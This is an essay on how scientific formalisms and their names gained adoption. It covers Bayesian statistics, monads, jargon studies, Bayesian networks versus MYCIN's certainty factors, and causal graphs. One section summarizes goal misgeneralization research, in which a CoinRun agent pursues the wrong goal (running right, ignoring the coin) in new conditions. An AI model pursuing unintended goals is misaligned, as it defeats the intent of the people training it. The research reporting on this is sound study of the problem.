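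The ideas changed along with the name. When I. J. Good defined a "neo-Bayesian" philosophy in 1958, he specified that it did not require equal priors. The new name may have helped supporters escape an old objection, but they had also changed the idea people objected to. The name did not stop opponents from objecting. In a discussion published in 1962, Irwin Bross complained that the Bayesians "would like to turn the clock back 150 years". According to Fienberg, most US statistics departments kept to the rival methods for several decades after the name caught on. Bayesian calculations became much more practical in the late 1980s, when statisticians took up new simulation methods.

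The Bayesians also named the incumbent. "Frequentist" had appeared in a statistics journal by 1936, but it became a common word for statistical methods only in the 1950s, when Bayesians used it to describe non-Bayesian methods. They also called those methods "classical", which Fienberg considers backwards because inverse probability is older. Naming the incumbent may have helped the Bayesians, since it made what most people called statistics look like one school among several.

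### Warm fuzzy things

Haskell is a programming language that grew out of a 1987 meeting. Hudak, Hughes and colleagues (2007) recall in *A History of Haskell* that more than a dozen similar languages already existed, and the group wanted a common one suitable for both teaching and research. Version 1.3, in May 1996, handled input and output with *monads*. In his talk *Wearing the hair shirt*, Peyton Jones (2003) said that the designers' biggest mistake had been to use the scary term "monad" instead of "warm fuzzy thing".

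A monad is a pattern for chaining steps that produce something more complicated than a plain value. Suppose one function looks up an employee's manager and another looks up a phone number, and either may find nothing. The monad supplies two operations. The first wraps a plain value as a successful result. The second, called *bind* and written >>=, passes a successful result to the next step and stops if there isn't one. So manager(Ana) >>= phone gives either a phone number or nothing, and the programmer doesn't have to check for failure after each lookup. The operations must obey three laws, one of which is that wrapping a value and binding it to a function gives the same answer as applying the function directly. Other versions of the two operations handle lists of possible answers or reading from a keyboard.

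The word comes from category theory, so a mathematician may recognise the laws at once. To most programmers it is opaque, and those who look it up will find a great deal of mathematics that they don't need to chain two lookups.

Microsoft's language F# offers a similar way of chaining steps under the name *computation expressions*. If beginners find F# easier than Haskell, the name is only one of several possible reasons, because the languages differ in other ways. A Haskell beginner meets monads as soon as a program prints something, whereas an F# program can print without them. Computation expressions also cover some patterns that aren't monads, so "monad" would have been inaccurate in F# as well as intimidating.

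Peyton Jones's remark was partly a joke, but it shows that a leading designer thought the name made people less willing to start learning about monads. "Warm fuzzy thing" is just as opaque as "monad", though, and a programmer who found it friendlier would still have to learn what bind does.

### One paper under two names

A paper on AI alignment comes closer to a comparison of two names for the same idea. It concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented the work at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021 as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published it in the same conference's proceedings as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

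The simplest experiment used a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, because it had learned to move right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

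The two abstracts describe this failure in almost the same words. In the 2021 abstract, the agent keeps its capabilities in new conditions "yet pursues the wrong objective", and in the 2022 abstract it "pursues the wrong goal". The 2022 abstract adds an example, an agent that still avoids obstacles but navigates to the wrong place. It also contrasts the failure with agents that do nothing sensible, and drops a sentence about how the risks differ from those of ordinary robustness problems. The example probably helps readers more than the change of term does.

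The new term, "goal misgeneralization", does have some advantages over "objective robustness". "Objective robustness" names the property that researchers want, so they have to add "failure" to refer to the problem. "Objective" can also mean "impartial". "Goal misgeneralization" refers directly to the problem and builds on "generalization", which machine-learning researchers know as the ability to do well on new data. But some readers liked "objective robustness" because it avoided a long-running argument about what the older term "inner alignment" meant.

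In a footnote to a later version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues say they took the new term from Shah and colleagues, whose own paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), came out that October. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) later used "goal misgeneralization" as a section heading and paired it with "capability misgeneralization". The term also appears in the titles of *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) and *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024).

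But these researchers define the term differently. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent earn a low reward in the new conditions and that, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Here τ is a record of the agent's behaviour, p_agt(τ) is its probability if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent is following an unoptimised rule. Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and also require that the system still be able to achieve the intended goal. Suppose the coin now sits on a ledge that the agent can't reach, and the agent runs expertly to the right. This could count as goal misgeneralization under the first definition but not the second. So a term's appearance in a title is weak evidence that anyone has adopted a particular formalism.

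### Jargon, acronyms and praise

Larger samples should make it easier to see whether wording matters. *Jargon in Science* reports that Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola examined 21,486 papers on caves, which anthropologists, geologists and zoologists study using separate vocabularies. They identified jargon from the glossaries of cave-science encyclopedias (Noichl 2021, *Jargon for Trouble*). Papers with more jargon in their titles and abstracts received fewer citations, according to Daily Nous' *Jargon & Citation in Philosophy* (2021). Martínez and Mammola present this relationship as causal in their title, *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*.

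Wording could plausibly affect citations because papers with common terms are easier to find in database searches, as *Title, abstract and keywords*, a guide for authors, notes. But specialised words often go with specialised subjects. *The relationship between manuscript title structure and success* examined about 2,400 papers from one ecology journal and found that those with a species or genus name in the title received 6.5 fewer citations on average. A paper about one beetle has fewer potential readers than a paper about insects, and deleting the beetle's name from the title wouldn't change that. Authors differ too, and Veresoglou and Agathokleous warn in *On the makeup of high-impact reviews in ecology* that native English speakers may favour certain wording and get more citations for other reasons. Success can also turn a technical term into ordinary vocabulary, once enough people use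 it.

Plainly written papers are not always cited more, either. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* tested common advice on writing abstracts across several disciplines and found that half of the recommendations, including those to be brief and clear, were associated with significantly fewer citations when followed.

Most new terms don't catch on. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* (Barnett and Doubleday, 2020) searched more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts, mostly in health and medicine, and found 1.1 million different acronyms. About 79% of them appeared no more than ten times. Only 11% appeared in another paper in the same journal within a year of their first use. The figure was 17% for acronyms of two characters and 8% for those of five or more. Short names may be easier to reuse, but authors may also give short names to things they expect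 to mention often. The study didn't measure citations, so it shows only how rarely new labels spread.

In the most detailed study, *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted how often grant applications used 139 words of praise, such as "unique" and "revolutionary". The sample included 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and 3,210 from one American university to two US government agencies. A typical application used about one such word per hundred. At the foundation, one more per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record, the field, the year and the readability of the text. This would raise a typical application's chance from about 15% to about 20%. For the US agencies, the increase in the odds works out at about 34%.

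Peng and colleagues then replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique". When they replaced every such word, about nine in ten of the US applications became less positive in tone. But a language model judged the tone, and no reviewer read the altered versions. When the analysis included both the promotional words and the tone score, the words still predicted funding, while the tone score no longer did. This counts against tone as the explanation, because if the words work by making an application sound more positive, they should predict funding less well once the analysis accounts for tone. The tone score is a rough measure, so this result isn't decisive.

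Applicants who used more of these words also tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways. That can't easily explain the funding result, because unusual applications did no better with the foundation. Other differences could explain it, such as the importance of the problem or help from a good grants office. Peng and colleagues call for direct causal tests and caution that their results may not apply to papers. The relationship may also have changed since most of their data were collected, because chatbots can now add words like "revolutionary" to any application. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) describes a sharp rise in the use of language models for grant writing after late 2022.

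None of these studies varied the name of a formalism. An experimenter could test the effect of a name by giving researchers the same paper with one of two names for the formalism, assigned at random, and recording who reads the paper, who can apply the formalism a week later and who still uses it after a year.

### Do names follow success?

A sceptic could argue that a formalism succeeds mostly for reasons other than its name, and that the name then seems well chosen because people have got used to it.

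The history of "Bayesian" fits this view best. Savage and others developed the theory before they settled on the label, and a word that Fisher had used dismissively became respectable as the methods did. "Monad" fits in part. One of the language's designers regretted the name, but it survived because programmers found the construction useful. But the view can't account for people who saw the word and gave up, and nobody knows how many there were.

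Dynamic programming is harder to classify because Bellman chose the name before he had most of his results. The method's later success can explain why the name now sounds natural, but it doesn't show whether the name protected his funding in the early years. The only evidence that it did is Bellman's own account, in which he misidentifies the Secretary of Defense at the time.

Later authors may simply have copied the term "goal misgeneralization" from the published papers, as the sceptic would expect. But that doesn't explain why Langosco and colleagues gave up their original term, "objective robustness", before most of this later work existed. They switched to the term Shah and colleagues were using, so a reader who searched for it could find both papers. If Shah and colleagues had adopted "objective robustness" instead, readers would have had the same benefit, and the later papers might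 well have used that name.

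## How did Bayesian networks replace certainty factors in AI?

David Heckerman joined Stanford's AI programme in the early 1980s after six years of training in physics, where he had needed probability constantly. People at Stanford told him that probability was a poor measure of uncertainty and that *certainty factors*, which had been developed there, were better. He recalls being taken aback in his career retrospective, *Heckerthoughts* (Heckerman, 2023). Over about the next six years, AI researchers came to accept probability, largely in the form of Bayesian networks.

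### Rules with numbers attached

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed certainty factors in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, an *expert system* (a program that reproduces a specialist's judgement) for meningitis and blood infections. MYCIN's knowledge consisted of rules, such as "if the organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps, then it is Staphylococcus". Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measured how much the evidence should change one's belief in the hypothesis. A factor of 1 meant that the evidence proved the hypothesis, −1 that it disproved it, and 0 that it made no difference.

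MYCIN combined certainty factors mainly with two formulas. If two rules supported the same hypothesis with positive factors a and b, the combined factor was a + b − ab. If the conclusion of one rule was the evidence for the next, MYCIN multiplied their factors. Heckerman's encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives the example of Mr Holmes, whose neighbours Watson and Mrs Gibbons phone to say his burglar alarm is ringing. Watson is a practical joker, so his call supports "alarm" with a factor of 0.5. Mrs Gibbons is more reliable, so her call has a factor of 0.9. The combined factor is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. The rule from "alarm" to "burglary" has a factor of 0.99, so the calls support "burglary" with a factor of 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94.

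Experts could add a rule without revising the others, and MYCIN performed as well as specialists did.

Before certainty factors, some of the earliest diagnostic programs used Bayes' theorem, but many AI researchers came to think it hopelessly intractable and too crude to express what experts know, according to Henrion, Breese and Horvitz in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991). A full probability table for n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, one for each combination of values except the last, which can be calculated because the probabilities add up to 1. Ten variables need 1,023 numbers, and 20 need more than a million. To avoid such large tables, programmers assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that symptoms were conditionally independent given the disease. This model, nicknamed "idiot Bayes", counts fever and chills as separate evidence even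 if they nearly always occur together. Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted to do without such assumptions. By the early 1980s certainty factors were the incumbent in expert systems, and supporters of probability had to win back people who had already rejected it.

### Eighty numbers instead of 1,023

There was an option between the full table and idiot Bayes. Pearl (1985), in *Bayesian Networks*, used a directed acyclic graph, like the one for the bag of two coins, and stored only the probability of each variable given its *parents*, the variables with arrows pointing into it:

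P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values, as Pearl (1986) notes in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*. If no variable has more than three parents, a network of ten variables needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 × 8 = 63 numbers, because without loops at least one variable has no parents, another has at most one and a third has at most two. An eleventh variable adds at most eight numbers to the network but doubles the full joint probability table.

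A Bayesian network needs fewer numbers only because it leaves out some arrows. A network with an arrow between every pair of variables needs all 1,023 numbers, so someone has to know which arrows to leave out. Pearl argued that people are good at this. A doctor who hesitates to estimate P(A | B) can usually say at once whether A depends on B when C is already known.

Bayesian networks also handle reasoning that certainty factors got badly wrong. Suppose Holmes gets a call that his burglar alarm is sounding, remembers that an earthquake can set it off, and then hears one reported on the radio. A burglary is now less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. But the certainty-factor rules from "newscast" to "earthquake" (0.9998), "earthquake" to "alarm" (0.95) and "alarm" to "burglary" (0.99) multiply to 0.94, which makes the report strong evidence of a burglary. Adding a rule that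 an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't work, because it would also apply on days when nobody had phoned about the alarm. Accuracy requires a separate rule for every combination of calls and newscasts, which brings back the problem of too many numbers.

In a network, one arrow runs from "burglary" to "alarm" and another from "earthquake" to "alarm". Suppose that each event independently has a 1% chance of happening on a given day, and that the alarm rings exactly when at least one happens. If the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary rises from 1% to about 50%, and news of an earthquake brings it back to 1%.

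A diagram of MYCIN's rules also consists of labelled arrows, so the two formalisms are easy to confuse. However, MYCIN's arrows run from evidence to hypothesis, the order in which the program reasons, while Pearl's usually run from cause to effect. In *Engines of Evidence* (2016), Pearl describes the change as modelling the domain instead of the procedures applied to it. This helped in practice because doctors find it easier to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom points to the disease.

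### Certainty factors as probabilities

In early 1985 Heckerman was a teaching assistant on one of Shortliffe's courses. As he listened to Shortliffe explain certainty factors, it occurred to him that they might be a disguised form of the *likelihood ratio*, L. This is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by L. Because L can be any number from 0 upwards, Heckerman had to squeeze it into the range from −1 to 1. That night he tried

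CF = (L − 1)/(L + 1)

The certainty factor rises from −1 at L = 0 toward 1 as L grows. It is 0 at L = 1, where the evidence is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Two findings that each have a likelihood ratio of L = 3 each have a certainty factor of 2/4 = 0.5, and MYCIN's rule combines these to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. In probability theory, if the findings are suitably independent, the ratios multiply to 9, which gives a certainty factor of 8/10 = 0.8. The difference is small. A factor of 0.75 corresponds to L = 7, so a patient who started with even odds of having the disease would have about an 88% chance of having it by MYCIN's rule and 90% by Bayes' theorem.

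Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) that MYCIN's method and the probabilistic one never differ by more than a few percent when one of the certainty factors is 0.5. They differ most when two nearly conclusive findings conflict. MYCIN's answer can then approach −1/2 while the probabilistic answer approaches −1/3.

Another translation removes the difference altogether for positive evidence. If CF = (L − 1)/L, then 1 − CF = 1/L. MYCIN's rule multiplies the values of 1 − CF, so it also multiplies the likelihood ratios. Two findings with L = 3 each have a certainty factor of 2/3, and these combine to 8/9, the certainty factor for L = 9. Heckerman mentioned a version of this translation in 1985 but set it aside as harder to work with, then used it in his encyclopedia article. It makes MYCIN's rule look to readers like Bayes' theorem in different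 notation, rather than the good approximation suggested by the first translation.

Heckerman also based his argument on Shortliffe and Buchanan's stated aims. They had themselves defined certainty factors in terms of probability. A positive factor was the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removed, and a negative one was the share of the existing belief that it removed. Under this definition, the order of the evidence matters. If the starting probability is 0.4, a factor of 0.7 followed by one of −0.5 takes it to 0.82 and then 0.41, but the reverse order takes it to 0.2 and then 0.76. Shortliffe and Buchanan had also listed properties that any way of combining evidence should have, including that order shouldn't matter. Heckerman dropped their definition but kept these properties, and within about a year he had proved that only a rescaled likelihood ratio has them all. Defenders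 of certainty factors then couldn't reject the probabilistic reading without giving up one of the model's original aims.

The translation relied on an assumption that few users of certainty factors knew they were making. The combination rule is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation. Idiot Bayes requires only independence given each hypothesis. The extra condition is nearly impossible to meet when there are three or more possible diseases. Suppose a patient has flu, a cold or an allergy. "Not flu" then covers both a cold and an allergy, and itchy eyes make an allergy more likely, which changes the chances of the other symptoms. Shortliffe and Buchanan had created the certainty-factor model to avoid unreasonable assumptions, but in this respect it assumed more than idiot Bayes. It was more flexible in other respects, since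 it could represent Holmes's neighbours as reacting to the alarm and not directly to the burglary. Heckerman emphasises the stronger assumption in his encyclopedia article but mentions only the flexibility in his retrospective.

The translation also helped with a common misunderstanding, which Horvitz and Heckerman discuss in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*. A certainty factor measures a change in belief, but people often read it as a degree of belief. Evidence with L = 3 raises a probability from 50% to 75%, but from 1% to only about 3%. MYCIN's own developers had asked experts for something closer to the final probability.

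None of this seems to have hurt MYCIN's performance, which didn't change much when Gregory Cooper and William Clancey varied the program's certainty factors. Defenders of certainty factors could therefore accept the whole translation and reply that the exact numbers were unimportant in practice.

Heckerman was nervous about Shortliffe's reaction, but Shortliffe was gracious and gave him papers to help him prepare a publication. That summer Heckerman presented the result at the first workshop on uncertainty in AI. Pearl and Peter Cheeseman had set off a debate about probability at a large AI conference the year before, and the supporters of probability welcomed his paper. Two of them, Ross Shachter and Jack Breese, were especially surprised to hear it from someone at Stanford. Most of this account comes from Heckerman's memory almost forty years later, which may be more favorable than what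 was written at the time. He recalls that his formula closely matched MYCIN's rule for chains of evidence, but in 1985 he reported "considerable disagreement" between the two for such chains and recommended dropping MYCIN's rule. He also recalls that critics of probability were still in the majority a year after the workshop.

### "Bayes net" or "Bayesian network"?

Pearl framed his 1985 paper for its audience, the annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society. Its abstract presents Bayesian networks as a way to achieve the aims of *connectionist* models, in which many simple units, connected somewhat like neurons, compute together. Each variable has its own small processor, which exchanges messages only with its neighbours. New evidence spreads through the network until the beliefs settle at the values that probability theory requires. This works without central supervision if there is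 only one path between any two variables. Messages can circulate indefinitely in networks with loops, so Pearl proposed workarounds such as merging variables.

He also tried to separate probability theory from the way textbooks presented it. He argued that textbooks, by starting from a huge table of joint probabilities, had put up "cultural barriers" to using the theory as a model of human thought.

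The name was still unsettled in 1985, when Edward Purcell, Pearl's first graduate student, visited him and Pearl asked whether he preferred "Bayes net" or "Bayesian network". Purcell recalls in a memoir printed alongside Nilsson's *Questions and Answers* that he voted for the second because it was more poetic. The paper itself uses both "Bayesian networks" and "Bayes networks".

A year later Pearl used "belief networks" in a title and said he would use "belief networks", "Bayesian networks" and "influence networks" interchangeably. He explained that the first two names emphasise that the numbers are probabilities and come from human judgement, and the third emphasises the direction of the arrows. He added that "causal network" may suit when the arrows represent causes. Ronald Howard and James Matheson had already introduced *influence diagrams* in 1981, which also include a decision-maker's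 choices and goals.

Eugene Charniak chose "Bayesian networks" for his 1991 tutorial because he found the name "completely neutral" about whether the networks represent beliefs, causes or something else (Charniak, *Bayesian Networks without Tears*). But the name does suggest that probabilities are degrees of belief, and a frequentist could reasonably have taken that as a reason not to read on, even though Heckerman points out that the same graphs work equally well with long-run frequencies.

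The choice of name seems to have had little effect. In the early 1990s, Heckerman and his colleagues were still writing about "belief networks" while Charniak and others wrote about "Bayesian networks", and researchers adopted the formalism under both names. The appeal to connectionism had no more effect. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, writes that the networks attracted little attention in cognitive modelling but flourished in expert systems. He attributes this success to their ability to reason both from causes to effects and from effects to causes, which expert systems of the late 1970s lacked. The builders of expert systems adopted the networks even though the 1985 paper was written for a different audience.

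### Lymph nodes

Heckerman remembers the main remaining criticism being that nobody had built a successful probabilistic expert system. Early Bayesian diagnosis programs might have counted, but they seem to have impressed few people in AI. The best-known answer to the criticism was Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope.

Pathologists already had trouble with some diagnoses. In a study of almost 9,000 cases, specialists had to change as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases, according to *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992). A patient with Hodgkin's disease could die if a pathologist mistook it for a harmless infection. Pathfinder eventually covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features. It used over 14,000 probabilities, most of them the judgements of one expert,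 Bharat Nathwani.

The first version combined evidence using a method loosely inspired by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's rival theory of belief, rather than probability. The group later switched to Bayes' theorem without telling Nathwani, who was testing cases. He exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

Heckerman then ran a formal test and reported it in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*. At each of the first three workshops on uncertainty, someone had argued that the choice of method made little difference in large real systems. He gave three methods the same probabilities and the same 26 cases, two of which he later dropped because the recorded observations were confusing. The first method was idiot Bayes, which he called "simple Bayes". The second multiplied likelihood ratios for each disease separately, as certainty factors do in effect,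 and then rescaled the results to sum to 1. The third was the group's original method. Nathwani saw the three sets of answers in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how well each reflected his own beliefs.

| Method | Nathwani's average rating | Best diagnosis chosen (of 24) | Added risk of death, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Likelihood ratios, close to certainty factors | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
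| Group's Dempster–Shafer method | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The last column gives the harm from wrong diagnoses as an equivalent risk of immediate death, based on Nathwani's judgements of how bad each mistake would be. By this measure the third method was much worse than the other two, adding the equivalent of a 1-in-100 chance of death. Simple Bayes and the stand-in for certainty factors scored the same. Nathwani rated simple Bayes higher, but with only 24 cases the difference in ratings was of borderline significance (p = 0.07).

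The extra independence assumption explains why he might have. Suppose three diseases start out equally likely, and each finding has a probability of 0.8 under the first, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95%. The second method counts the findings as evidence for the second disease as well as the first, because 0.6 is also higher than the average probability under the other two diseases. After rescaling, it gives the first disease 57% and the second 43%.

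The test has obvious weaknesses as a case for probability. Nathwani both supplied the probabilities and judged the results, and Heckerman warned against extending the results to other fields. The third method was also a poor representative of Dempster and Shafer's theory. Heckerman called it "naive", the work of novices, and pointed out that it ignored evidence against a disease, so a disease kept its score even when a finding ruled it out. Woodhouse's complaint about comparing early fluxions with mature differential calculus applies here too.

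The test also didn't involve a Bayesian network. The best-rated method, simple Bayes, used the assumption that had given probability a bad reputation among AI researchers, and it did well partly because the team had merged features that were obviously related. In five cases Nathwani preferred the likelihood-ratio method, apparently because simple Bayes had counted related findings twice. A network can represent such relationships, and Heckerman added them in Pathfinder IV. His dissertation, *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, compares that version with Pathfinder III, which still used simple Bayes. To make the network feasible to build, he let Nathwani consider two diseases at a time and draw a small network of the features that distinguished them. A program then merged the small networks into a large one.

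### A dog in the yard

Bayesian networks were popular among AI researchers who studied uncertainty, but by 1991 they hadn't spread much further. Charniak thought this was "probably because the ideas and techniques are not that easy to understand". His tutorial in *AI Magazine* was for readers who knew little probability.

"Bayesian Networks without Tears" opens with a toy example in which Charniak comes home and wants to know whether his family is out. They often leave a light on when they go, and they put the dog in the yard, where he may hear her bark. The dog also goes out when she has bowel trouble. If the light is on but he hears no barking, the chance that the family is out is about 50%. The network has five variables and needs 10 numbers, while a full joint probability table would need 31. Charniak then joins the network to a copy of itself, with nonsense labels such as "towel-problem",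 to show that ten variables need only 21 numbers.

He defines the networks formally only after this. That order was probably a good one, because in the experiments on comparison, people who studied cases before reading the general principle learned most. He explains which variables are "d-connected", rather than the more common "d-separated", because he finds it slightly easier to understand. He admits that someone made up the numbers in all his examples, but he cites a study in which doctors' estimates were close to frequencies that researchers later collected, except that the doctors were too quick to call things impossible.

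The evidence here doesn't show how many readers the tutorial converted, and difficulty wasn't the only possible obstacle. Calculating exact probabilities in a network is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method is fast for every network. Charniak warned that some networks with only tens of variables could take too long. He knew of at least two software packages for readers who didn't want to program the algorithms themselves. In the same issue of the magazine, Henrion and colleagues blamed the bad reputation of decision theory and probability, which many AI researchers still believed were intractable and couldn't express the richness of human knowledge.

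### What the critics wanted from a theory of uncertainty

Some critics' objections went deeper than the number of probabilities. Lotfi Zadeh, who invented *fuzzy sets*, was interested in vagueness. Someone can know that a man is exactly 178 centimetres tall and still not know whether to call him tall. Zadeh would say that the man is tall to some degree, perhaps 0.6. The 0.6 isn't a 60% chance that he is tall, because no further measurement could settle the question.

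Shafer wanted to distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it. Suppose a witness who is reliable 80% of the time says that a door was locked. In Shafer's theory, this supports "locked" to degree 0.8. The other 0.2 stays uncommitted instead of supporting "unlocked", because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right. If a second, independent witness of the same reliability agrees, the support rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. MYCIN's rule gives the same answer, 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96. A Bayesian has to start with a prior probability that the door was locked, even with no information about the door.

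*A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, a paper from the 1980s, grants that probability concerns degrees of belief, while fuzzy sets concern vagueness and Dempster–Shafer theory concerns evidential support. On this view, a fuzzy set isn't meant to be a probability, so Heckerman's translation doesn't apply to it.

Supporters of probability had a more general argument, which goes back to the physicist Richard Cox. Heckerman presents it with three assumptions: a single number can express a person's belief in a statement; belief in "x and y" depends only on belief in y and belief in x given y; and belief in "not x" depends only on belief in x. Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions imply that beliefs must obey the rules of probability.

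The proof is valid, but Shafer had reason to reject the third assumption, because the support for a statement doesn't determine the support for its negation. The support for "unlocked" is 0 with either no witness or one witness, while the support for "locked" rises from 0 to 0.8 when there is a witness. Zadeh could object earlier in the argument, since a vague statement such as "he is tall" may not be simply true or false. The theorem therefore shows that a critic must reject at least one of its assumptions to avoid probability, as Shafer was willing to do.

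Some supporters of certainty factors and fuzzy sets offered a weaker defence, that these were better models of how people reason. Henrion and colleagues replied that there was almost no evidence for this, and that a decision aid should improve on human reasoning, just as a calculator improves on mental arithmetic. That seems a good reply when a program has to choose a diagnosis. It doesn't address Shafer's point about ignorance, although Heckerman accepts that people can reason with upper and lower bounds on a probability when they can't give an exact one.

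### What persuaded people

Heckerman says that representing and using conditional independence made reasoning under uncertainty practical, and that this was "largely responsible" for AI's move to probability. He thus credits the formalism and its algorithms rather than its framing. The order of events mostly supports him. His translation was public in 1985, but most critics remained unconvinced and still wanted a working system. In 1988 Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a method for exact calculation in networks with loops, and by 1991 an improved version was the fastest for most applications. By 1992 pathologists were using a commercial version of Pathfinder from Intellipath, a company that Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani had founded. Heckerman, Horvitz and Breese also started Knowledge Industries to build systems for other kinds of diagnosis, and Microsoft bought it to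 hire them. But Heckerman had a stake in this story, and the people who built the rival systems might give a different account.

Pearl put more weight on mathematical precision. Some readers had accused him of "substituting mathematics for clarity". He answered in 1993, in a passage Nilsson quotes, that people accepted the networks precisely because he and others had turned diagrams into "mathematically defined objects". In a Bayesian network, the arrows between variables such as "burglary" and "alarm" have exact meanings, and so do the missing arrows. A simple test on the graph shows which variables are independent given which others. Programs can use this to skip calculations, and experts can use it to find mistakes in the model.

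Influence diagrams offer a partial test of this view, because they look much like Bayesian networks and appeared a few years earlier. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, argues that they had only a mild influence on automated reasoning because they originally lacked the formal basis for reading off independence and calculating efficiently. If he is right, a familiar picture wasn't enough to get a formalism adopted. But Howard and Matheson designed their diagrams for decision analysts, who had different needs, and Pearl was comparing them with his own invention. Heckerman says that Pearl began his work on networks after hearing Howard talk about influence diagrams, which would make their influence considerable, but Pearl traces the idea to a 1976 paper on how people read.

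Heckerman says that Howard and Matheson were in turn inspired by PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration system that used a variant of certainty factors. If so, Bayesian networks derive partly from certainty factors, the formalism they replaced.

Framing probably mattered most among the people who had built the certainty-factor model. Heckerman called his result an interpretation of the model, though he could have presented it as a refutation, and he derived it from Shortliffe's own list of requirements. Shortliffe, one of the model's inventors, later joined him in writing *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. Its abstract presents the belief network as a repair of the older model, similar to it but firmly grounded in probability and able to overcome many of its limitations.

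## Why did epidemiologists take up causal graphs sooner than economists?

In the 1990s Pearl developed causal graphs for researchers who have to work out causes without an experiment. An arrow in these graphs represents a cause, which it need not do in a Bayesian network. *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) presented the graphs as a mathematical language for combining statistics with knowledge of the subject. Epidemiologists and economists both had a use for such a language, since neither can make people smoke or leave school for an experiment. Epidemiologists began adopting causal graphs around 1999, but economists still rarely used them in 2022. Causal graphs are now an incumbent formalism, and finite factored sets are one proposed successor.

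### Two scores for every student

Economists already had a formalism for causes, called *potential outcomes*. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) trace it to Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments, which the statistician Donald Rubin extended to other kinds of data in 1974.

Suppose some students get tutoring before a test. Each student has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the score with tutoring, and Y(0), the score without it. The effect of tutoring on a student is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both scores for the same student, so researchers usually estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over all students.

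If a lottery decides who gets tutoring, the two groups are alike on average and a researcher can compare their scores. If students choose for themselves, the keener ones may sign up, and they would have scored higher anyway. The researcher then has to assume *ignorability*, which means that among students with the same characteristics L, such as earlier grades, the choice of tutoring is independent of Y(1) and of Y(0). Under this assumption, the researcher can compare tutored and untutored students within each group and average the differences. The hard part is deciding which characteristics to include in L.

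### Chains, forks and colliders

In a causal graph, an arrow represents a possible direct effect, and a missing arrow represents the assumption that there is none. Greenland, Pearl and Robins (1999), in *Causal Diagrams for Epidemiologic Research*, use the example of a study of antihistamines and asthma in young children. Air pollution affects antihistamine use and bronchial reactivity (how strongly the airways react to irritants). Sex affects reactivity and asthma. Reactivity affects antihistamine use and asthma, and antihistamines may affect asthma. Reactivity is in the middle of all three basic patterns:

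| Pattern | Example | Ignoring reactivity | Controlling for reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | pollution → reactivity → asthma | open | blocked |
| Fork | antihistamines ← reactivity → asthma | open | blocked |
| Collider | pollution → reactivity ← sex | blocked | open |

Two variables can be statistically associated only if a path between them is open. The collider works like Holmes's burglar alarm, where a burglary and an earthquake are unrelated until the alarm rings. Pollution and sex are likewise unrelated among all children. But if a child with highly reactive airways breathes clean air, something else must explain the reactivity, so sex becomes a more likely explanation.

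Longer paths follow the same rules. A set of controls blocks a path if it includes the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and the set includes neither the collider nor any of its effects. If the controls block every path between two variables, the variables are *d-separated* and therefore independent given the controls.

To estimate the effect of antihistamines on asthma, a researcher has to block every path that starts with an arrow into "antihistamines", without controlling for anything antihistamines affect. Controlling for reactivity blocks three of the four such paths here but opens the fourth, antihistamines ← pollution → reactivity ← sex → asthma, so the researcher also has to control for pollution or sex.

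### Tutored students in college

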